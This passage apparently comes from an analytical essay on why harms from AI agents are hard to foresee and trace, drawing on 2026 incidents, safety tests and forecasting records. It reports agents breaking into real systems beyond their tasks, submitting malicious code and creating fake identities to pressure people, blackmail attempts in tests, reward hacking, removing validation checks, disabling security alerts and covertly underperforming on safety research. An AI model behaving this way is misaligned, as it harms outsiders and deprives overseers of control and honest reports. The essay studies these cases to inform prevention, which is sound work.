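Chan and colleagues' predictions about harms are harder to assess than their prediction of the trend. They expected systemic, delayed harms, in which actions that each look trivial add up to lasting damage. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. They also worried that training a recommendation system to increase engagement over months would reward it for changing what its users want.

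The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. It also cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. These findings fit the prediction loosely, since they concern AI in general and nobody can yet say how much agents contributed. But delayed harms would appear in statistics last, so finding little evidence after three years counts only slightly against the prediction.

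They also expected people to lose power. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system, or many groups might each delegate a little more because the added risk from each step looks too small to worry about. People would then be governed by decisions they couldn't find the reasons for. This had become a public dispute by November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive rejects that position in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, and distinguishes AI that governs from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car.

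Amodei's distinction works well for driving. It is less clear for an agent that decides which benefit claims an official should investigate, because enough jobs like that add up to a good deal of governing. The gradual version of the 2023 prediction could come true without anybody favouring a handover. Some users approve almost every request an agent makes, or let it act without their approval. This is some small-scale evidence for the prediction, but it is far from a society losing control of its decisions.

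The prediction that power would concentrate in a few hands has held up better. Chan and colleagues borrowed the term "coding elite" for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control widely used algorithms. They expected large companies to gain most because scaling up a model is expensive. AI developers have since announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that freely downloadable models significantly benefit people with fewer resources.

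The last category was harms that nobody had yet identified. Some such harms were almost certain, but the paper named two behaviours that might produce them. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. The other was the pursuit of goals that help with almost any task, such as acquiring money or avoiding being switched off. At the time, the evidence for the second was text in which models expressed such goals, and Chan and colleagues warned that expressing a goal is different from acting on it.

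By 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models, acting autonomously, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and gone beyond its assigned task, Business Today reports. OpenAI ran the agent and identified it, so attribution was not the obstacle here. The break-in is consistent with the worry about unplanned power-seeking, but a single case doesn't establish why the agent did it.

### Why waiting for harm is expensive

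In the earlier example, fifty agents took ten harmful actions a day without review. If the deployer needs two weeks to notice the problem, find the cause and install a correction, the agents take another 140 harmful actions in the meantime. That figure assumes each action is independent, but an error on Monday can affect what an agent does on Tuesday. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's failures can compound before anyone detects them, for example when it manages a patient's treatment or adjusts the distribution of electricity, and warns that some of the consequences may be irreversible.

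A single mistaken action can also be impossible to undo. Marta's agent could cancel a reservation, but it couldn't have taken back a confidential email once it was sent. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall it after finding a dangerous flaw.

Some harms are too small to notice in any single case. Suppose thousands of AI travel agents hold refundable rooms as Marta's did. No single cancellation would be worth a complaint, but small guesthouses might have more empty rooms each year and eventually stop offering free cancellation to anyone. By then, the owners would struggle to show that AI agents were responsible, because travellers also cancelled bookings before the agents existed.

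The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argues that a technology is controllable in its early stages, when too little is known to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). His example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on air quality and social life. Later the effects were obvious, but by then other technologies depended on the car.

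This "dilemma of control" is a good argument for acting early, but Collingridge thought attempts to forecast a new technology's effects were doomed. He wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and reverse it at little expense. The firm might, for example, give an agent a short trial with refundable bookings and a spending limit before reorganising its travel department around it.

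Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have known to pay for monitoring it. This seems right. Collingridge's advice reduces how much a deployer has to foresee, but the deployer still has to predict which actions will be hard to reverse.

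The history of leaded petrol suggests a different limitation, which is that foresight is of little use unless someone has both the authority and a reason to act on it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that many experts warned about its likely effects on health in 1925, soon after it went on sale in the United States. The gradual phase-out began only in the 1970s.

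The dilemma is also less severe than it appears. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of four decades of experience with environmental and safety risks, finds that societies often managed them well. Sometimes the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. Engineers built several layers of protection into civil aviation and into nuclear power, which Collingridge had regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma. In both industries, a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

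The same review finds that technologies are hardest to control when the harm depends on how people respond to them, or when their capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. Both are true of AI agents. A few developers train the leading models, which should make agents easier to control, but almost anyone can deploy one.

### How weak accountability raises the value of foresight

Companies have a reason to prevent harms they might have to pay for, but that reason weakens if nobody can trace the harm to them. Suppose a precaution costs *k* a year and reduces the annual probability of a harm of size *H* by *d*. The precaution is worthwhile for society if *d* × *H* > *k*. A company that cares only about what it might have to pay will take the precaution only if *q* × *d* × *H* > *k*, where *q* is the probability that victims trace the harm to the company and collect the full amount.

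A €10,000 precaution that reduces the chance of a €1 million harm by two percentage points prevents €20,000 of expected harm. A firm that expects to pay for every harm it causes would take the precaution. If victims win compensation only 20% of the time, the firm expects to save just €4,000 and would not take it. The firm breaks even when victims succeed half the time. A court could compensate by multiplying damages by five, but it would have to know the 20% figure, and many deployers could not pay €5 million.

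The less liability deters harm, the more important other forms of prevention become. Kolt gives another reason they matter, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual tools for controlling someone who acts on another's behalf, may not work well on agents that operate at great speed and scale. Poor records also make it harder to learn from failures, since an engineer who can't find the cause of one incident has little information to help prevent the next.

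A firm that escapes liability for harm has less reason to look for it in advance. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about reward hacking, which designers may know about and still tolerate if the harm falls on other people. When harm is hard to trace, foresight is therefore more valuable to society, but companies are less inclined to pay for it. Some will take precautions anyway, to protect their reputation or because they care about the people affected. If they don't, a regulator, a platform or a large customer has to require them to.

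### When the first failure could be catastrophic

People can learn from a failure only if they get a chance to try again. At Davos in January 2025, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared AI safety to building aeroplanes, where sometimes something bad happens and people fix it. RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called several of Ng's claims "deadly wrong" and replied that nobody knows how to control machines as smart as people.

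Ng's comparison with aviation is better than Bengio's reply suggests, but it doesn't support waiting for accidents. A plane crash is terrible but limited, and other planes keep flying while investigators work out what happened. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that the aviation industry tracks minor failures meticulously and has redundant protections, so much of the learning happens without a crash. Minor misbehavior by AI agents could provide similar warnings if people record and investigate it. This would not help with a system whose first failure is irreversible.

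People disagree about how likely that is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio helped to lead and which covers evidence from before December 2025, concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control entirely, although they were improving in relevant areas. In September 2026, Business Today reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science personally judged the probability of human extinction from misaligned AI within the decade to be more than 10%. Even if the probability were a hundred times lower, at about 0.1%, the expected loss would be about eight million lives.

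A precaution is justified only if it reduces the risk, but a large expected loss weakens the case for waiting until the evidence is conclusive. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) therefore recommends testing for catastrophic risks separately, and as a high priority, before large-scale deployment. These tests have to include deliberate attempts to make the system fail, since ordinary use may never reveal the danger.

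### Objections to looking so far ahead

Chan and colleagues took seriously the possibility that progress would be slow, because researchers had been overoptimistic about AI for decades and benchmarks often failed to measure what people cared about. This objection has mostly not held up. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median guess for METR's longest task length at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the release of one new model, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

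Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success, covers only software, and doesn't show that a model is reliable. But the coding tasks that agents can complete reliably have also grown longer, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unreliability is also no reason to worry less, because an agent that people trust with a day's work and that fails half the time needs more forethought than one that almost always succeeds.

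Failures may discourage some companies from deploying agents. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade large firms to hand over control. But Chan and colleagues expected hype and investment to overcome such caution, citing earlier systems that companies kept deploying despite repeated failures. A failure also deters a deployer mainly when the deployer suffers from it. Marta's firm, for example, got its cheap trip, so it has good reason to use the agent again.

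Another complaint is that warnings about future agents make them sound inevitable, which excuses the people who build them. The 2023 paper argued that someone can campaign to ban a system while also studying how to limit its harm if the campaign fails. It proposed tracking and limiting the computing power used for training, a licensing body modelled on the American drug regulator, and a threshold of agency above which a system could not be used in sectors such as energy or criminal justice. These proposals would make no sense if the outcome were fixed. Two executives have since disagreed about whether there is a choice. In 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that a slowdown would not happen, while Dario Amodei suggested that companies may need to slow or pause some deployments to give workers time to adapt, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI,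 Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

Concern about future harm could also draw attention away from people AI is already harming. This worry has some basis. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on emerging risks and acknowledges that its scope is narrower than that of the previous edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It leaves these subjects to other assessments, so total attention to them may not have fallen. Chan and colleagues presented their work as a continuation of research on existing harms, and expected many of the new harms to fall on the same marginalised groups. Keeping better records of what agents do would help both Rui and the victims of future accidents.

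A controlled release is a way to find harms before wide deployment, and it may teach people more than any amount of prediction. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers experimented with autonomous agents for two weeks and documented ten substantial vulnerabilities, along with numerous failures involving safety, privacy and the interpretation of goals. Somebody still has to decide before such a trial what the agents may access, what to record and when to stop. Chan and colleagues also recommend small experiments and simulations for finding harms early, but warn that failing to observe a harm doesn't show that a system is safe. A two-week trial would probably miss an agent that gradually leaves guesthouses without guests, though it would be long enough to catch one that deletes the wrong file.

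## Why harms from autonomous AI are hard to foresee

Foreseeing a kind of harm is much easier than foreseeing a particular event. Someone at the company that built the agent could have predicted that an AI travel agent on a tight budget would sometimes hold rooms it didn't need, but not that it would leave a dozen of Rui's rooms empty that particular week. This difference also matters in court. When people say that nobody could have foreseen an accident, they often mean only that nobody could have predicted when it would happen and whom it would harm.

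Most precautions require only an idea of the kind of harm and roughly how often it will happen. The builder could limit its agent to one hotel booking at a time without knowing about Rui. An insurer can price fire cover without knowing which house will burn because it has decades of claims to work from. Nobody has decades of records on AI agents, and the models change every few months.

### How agents surprise the people who use them

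The most basic reason these harms are hard to foresee is that the person who sets the goal doesn't choose the steps. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create and carry out examples of how to interact with web pages. It came across a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through the form. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. The tip ended up in spam and never reached the investigation. Anthropic disclosed the case itself.

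A ban on submitting forms would have stopped this tip, but no list of bans can cover everything. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says that much of what people call autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". Even a clear instruction can leave blanks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told by its user not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well, and disabled security alerts. Chan and colleagues distinguish such surprises from bugs, since software can work as its designers intended and still do something they never considered. It is easy to predict that an agent given an open-ended instruction will sometimes do something permitted but unwanted, even though the particular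 action is hard to foresee.

Long tasks add another difficulty because errors build up. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it finishes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Agents catch many of their own mistakes, so real figures should be better. But an uncorrected mistake also changes the conditions for every later step.

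In January 2026, during a security exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*, it tried and failed eight times to abandon the task, then looked for other ways to finish it. It then broke into a real organisation's machine and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic found the case months later in its own transcripts and notified the organisation. Any tester would expect some long runs to go wrong, but to predict this one, they would have had to guess the first mistake and everything that followed from it.

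Reward hacking means scoring well in an unintended way. In a famous early example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average. This kind of failure was familiar, since people have always found ways to meet a target without doing the job, but to foresee the lagoon the researchers would have had to search the game as thoroughly as the program did.

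In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames much of the recent AI misbehaviour on training models to maximise narrow measures such as task completion. He quotes OpenAI agents that recognised an action as out of scope but continued, citing an impossible task and "peers doing it". He recommends specialised applications with carefully calibrated measures of success. This would probably help, but the CoastRunners agent was trained to play a single game and still exploited its measure of success.

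Agents also adopt subgoals that nobody asked for. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to provoke misbehaviour in its models, and these auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. Researchers predicted this kind of behaviour long ago, but specific incidents remain hard to foresee because the subgoal an agent adopts depends on the obstacles it meets and what it can access.

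When an agent's surroundings differ from those in its tests, the tests may also fail to show what kind of harm it could cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the Opus 4.6 break-in and three similar cases. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. When Anthropic later questioned the Opus 4.6 version about the machine it had attacked, the model answered 79% of the time that someone had built the machine for the exercise, and otherwise that it was a real machine included in the exercise. It never concluded that the owner was probably an outsider. A properly sealed test contains no outsiders, so repeating it would not show how an agent treats them.

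Models that recognise tests are a more troubling problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and might deliberately underperform on them. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

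OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so test results can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. The models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them. But testers can't correct a result if they don't know whether it is too good or too bad. And if a model avoided some behaviour whenever it suspected a test, its developer might not learn that this kind of harm existed.

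Finally, tests of one agent provide little information about what many agents will do together. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, not counting larger groups. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Testing Mythos 5 alone could not have revealed this behavior, because it would have had no rival to shut down.

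Agents can also cause harm together without any of them misbehaving. Suppose hundreds of AI travel agents hold refundable rooms in Lisbon. The city looks full, prices rise, and the agents respond by holding rooms earlier. Each agent might pass every test its builder could think of. Financial markets have seen similar feedback, so this kind of harm is not entirely new. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to correlated orders from retail investors' AI agents.

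### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without causing harm. If each run independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So the test rules out rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3,000 harmful runs in a million.

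| Runs without harm | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Harmful runs in a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

When testing finds no harmful runs, the upper limit on the rate of harm, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without harm. If each run lasts an hour, that is about 342 years of agent time. A developer can run many copies at once, but a person or program still has to check the results and recognize any harm.

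The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs are really 50 scenarios repeated 20 times, and the scenario mostly determines what the agent does, the evidence is closer to that of 50 runs. It then cannot rule out a rate of nearly 6%, or 58,000 in a million.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. An agent might do harm half the time when its task is impossible, and never otherwise. If one test run in 10,000 involves an impossible task, a 1,000-run test will find no harm 95% of the time. If one task in 50 is impossible in real use, the agent will cause harm in 1% of runs, or 10,000 in a million, which is more than three times the bound. A longer test with the same mix of tasks would give a more precise estimate of the harm rate for that mix, but not for real use.

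Passing a safety test in one scenario is weak evidence that a model will behave safely in another. Exame recounts an experiment in fictional companies in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic changed its training and reported in May 2026 that several later models made no blackmail attempts in the test, but warned that they might have had prior knowledge of it and that the result didn't guarantee how they would behave in other situations. A follow-up study used new scenarios, and in one of them Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs, concealing 11 of them. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's improvement was illusory, because Gemini is a different company's model and the researchers had chosen scenarios likely to produce failures.

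### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered several of these mechanisms at once while testing whether agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute ran the test 122 times across seven models. AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, giving the agents internet access and disabling the filters against cyber misuse.

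In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

The overall rate of 8% is misleading because the models behaved so differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs), which leaves one case in the other models' 79 runs. With only 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

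In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute could identify the agents from its records because it was running them. Reporter.gr's *Το AI της Anthropic δημιούργησε ψεύτικες ταυτότητες* reports that agents also sent messages meant to manipulate real people, which the institute had not seen before.

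The trigger was a fairly ordinary mistake. Live Science reports that the institute had misconfigured some tasks, which made the intended solution difficult or impossible. Some agents that got stuck then looked for other ways to solve the tasks, including ways outside the test.

Telling such an agent that its target is real may not stop it. The institute tested this by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its run so far and letting it continue. In some replays, the researchers changed the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be harmful, it often agreed, but it attacked anyway when they let it continue. Its mistaken justifications always treated real targets as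 simulated, never the reverse, which the institute regards as evidence of motivated reasoning.

When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack was fairly predictable once a run had reached that point, but it was much harder to know at the outset which runs would get there. Monitoring the run with a program would therefore have been easier than predicting its course beforehand.

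Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures might not be limited to cybersecurity. The claim about monitoring is hard to check because the institute's test didn't use those systems. Nor can the 21% rate be used to estimate how often the conduct would occur in ordinary use, where the filters are on.

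Under the test conditions, though, the behaviour wasn't rare. It occurred in 21% of runs, so 13 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. The institute could discover the problem without millions of runs, but it had to watch the runs as they happened. It is now building real-time monitoring into its evaluations.

### METR's review of Anthropic's confidence

Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in its own models, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. The rating was "very low" in February, according to ITmedia, and "low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that relevant behaviour could change suddenly as models grow, and that some misbehaviour may appear only in particular contexts. Any of these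 would make past tests a poor guide to the next model.

METR examined this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

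They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly quick and done with limited access, so it is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

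A safety assurance based on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds once those capabilities grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and a threshold gives little warning if the people relying on it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

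### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress could show how long such an assurance will last, but most of the recent ones were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

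| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI can complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
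| AI researchers, median: AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts did better. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks it checked. The exception was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench measures hacking, the ability most relevant to the break-ins of 2026.

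Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

Nearly all these forecasts were about what AI could do, and none predicted who would be hurt. But forecasts of ability affect when people take precautions. A laboratory that expects AI to have dangerous hacking skills in two years may not isolate its tests this year.

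AI systems may soon make better forecasts themselves. One won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition, in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). But a deployer needs to answer conditional questions, such as how likely a serious loss becomes if it gives an agent a payment card. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the types that nobody yet knows how well the new forecasters can answer.

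There may also be a limit to how predictable events are. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on sports results and film revenues. He still considers it about 70% likely that AI forecasters will far outperform the best humans. If they do, deployers might get much better estimates of how often agents will do harm. The effect on Rui's guesthouse would probably still be unpredictable, since it depended on one week's air fares.

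### Whether people ignored the warnings

People can also use the difficulty of prediction as an excuse. Most of the 2026 incidents were of kinds described years earlier. The CoastRunners boat example was already ten years old, and Chan and colleagues had named both reward hacking and the pursuit of unrequested subgoals in 2023. The intrusion at Hugging Face also followed earlier warning signs. Scott Cadzow, who chairs a European standards committee on securing AI, told Live Science that security experts had been "raising the alarm bells about AI for years" and that the incidents changed nothing for them.

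On this view, the mistake was failing to act on the warnings. The UK institute chose to allow internet access in a hacking test, and nobody checked that Anthropic's supposedly offline tests were offline. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts how David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and blamed the industry's culture. Robinson argued that companies weren't nearly careful enough and that rules alone wouldn't fix this.

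Later events support this view. The institute's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard. Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its task. None of these steps required a scientific advance, and all of them could have been taken earlier.

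But a correct warning can still be a poor guide to what to do. The UK institute and others had long worried that models might sabotage AI safety research, and *AI 2027* made this central to its story. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the real sessions where researchers had noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it as misalignment.

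People had foreseen this kind of harm but had mostly expected it to come from a model with a plan. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees no evidence of a plan and suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. A monitor looking for a plot would have missed this case. Adding an instruction to be careful, an obvious remedy, widened the gap by half.

Researchers have also issued many warnings that rarely include an estimate of how often the harm will occur, and a deployer can't guard equally against every harm described. But sealing a hacking test from the internet takes little effort and the possible harm is obvious, so "nobody could have foreseen it" is a bad excuse for leaving the connection open. It is a somewhat better excuse for a builder who didn't think of refundable rooms.

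### What each method of anticipation could have caught

Scenario planning, in which people imagine how things might go wrong and decide what they would do, is a good way to identify kinds of harm. If someone at the UK institute had asked what a capable agent would do with an impossible task and an internet connection, that alone might have prevented the attack on the software project. Marta's builder might have learned of the danger of hoarding by spending an afternoon with a few hotel owners. But scenarios don't come with reliable probabilities, and people tend to plan for the vivid ones.

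Simulation can help estimate how often some failures will occur. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. For agents, another model imitates the tools' responses. This could plausibly have caught the false police tip if enough of the simulated tasks involved web forms. It would be less likely to catch the harm to Rui, because a simulated booking site has no guesthouse owner turning away other guests unless somebody thinks to include one. The model can also detect that it is in a test if the imitation is inconsistent. OpenAI also uses AI auditors to search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. These auditors can show that a model is capable of inventing records to replace lost ones, but not how often it will do so for a customer.

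In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users before making it generally available. In an account reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their defences. A staged release works well for catching frequent problems while few people are exposed to them, but it is much worse at catching rare ones. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 runs. A staged release also does nothing about harm during the developer's own testing, which is when all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened.

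Incident reporting might have prevented some of those break-ins. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. If someone had noticed it at the time, the company could have checked its other tests for live connections before running newer models in them.

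Such cases are hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the January incident because its transcripts weren't included. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The later search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reports also have to arrive quickly to be useful to others, but OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had entered a Medicare statistics system.

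All of this depends on somebody recognising an incident. Anthropic could search its transcripts for internet addresses that shouldn't have been there, but the records of Marta's agent would show Rui's loss as the successful cancellation of one booking for a dozen rooms, and Rui may not know that an agent made it.

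## Linking a harmful action to whoever deployed the agent

Rui's records show that the agent booked the rooms in the name of Marta's firm, so he can ask the firm what happened. Many agents leave much less identifying information. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The company can see and block the requests, but it usually can't tell who is running the agent, so it can't ask them to fix it.

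Agents use the same accounts, networks and phone systems as people and leave many of the same traces, so they are not inherently more anonymous. A human intruder can be just as hard to identify, but agents work faster, contact many outside systems, and can do harm that nobody intended.

### Why neither side can trace an agent alone

When an agent relies on a model that another company hosts, the host's logs could identify the account behind the agent if somebody knew which request to look for. Suppose a host handles ten million requests an hour, and a company whose server was overwhelmed reports that the trouble began at 14:02. The host would have received about 167,000 requests in that minute. In one of them, the agent might have asked the model what to do with a list of prices, but the host's log wouldn't show that the agent then contacted the company's server thousands of times.

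The account may also belong to a different company from the one that deployed the agent. Marta's firm bought its travel agent from a builder, and the builder probably pays the host to use the model. The host's logs would then lead to the builder, which would have to search its own records to find Marta's firm. Each extra company adds a search and a chance that someone has already deleted the records.

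Investigators can use platform records, payment trails and court orders to link a harmful action to whoever deployed the agent. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods work for individual incidents, but doubt that they can keep up with large numbers of agents. They point to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The comparison is loose, because NIST handles that backlog alone, while many companies and police forces could share the work of tracing agents. But each trace requires organisations with no prior relationship to cooperate, which is slow.

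### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The company's own monitoring detected them, and staff removed them, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then, it had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

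Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion and reconstructed in hours what would usually have taken days. Even with such a good record, it didn't know whose agents they were. The agents were running on an unreleased OpenAI research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested that the attacker had either manipulated a hosted model into ignoring its restrictions or used a freely downloadable model that had none.

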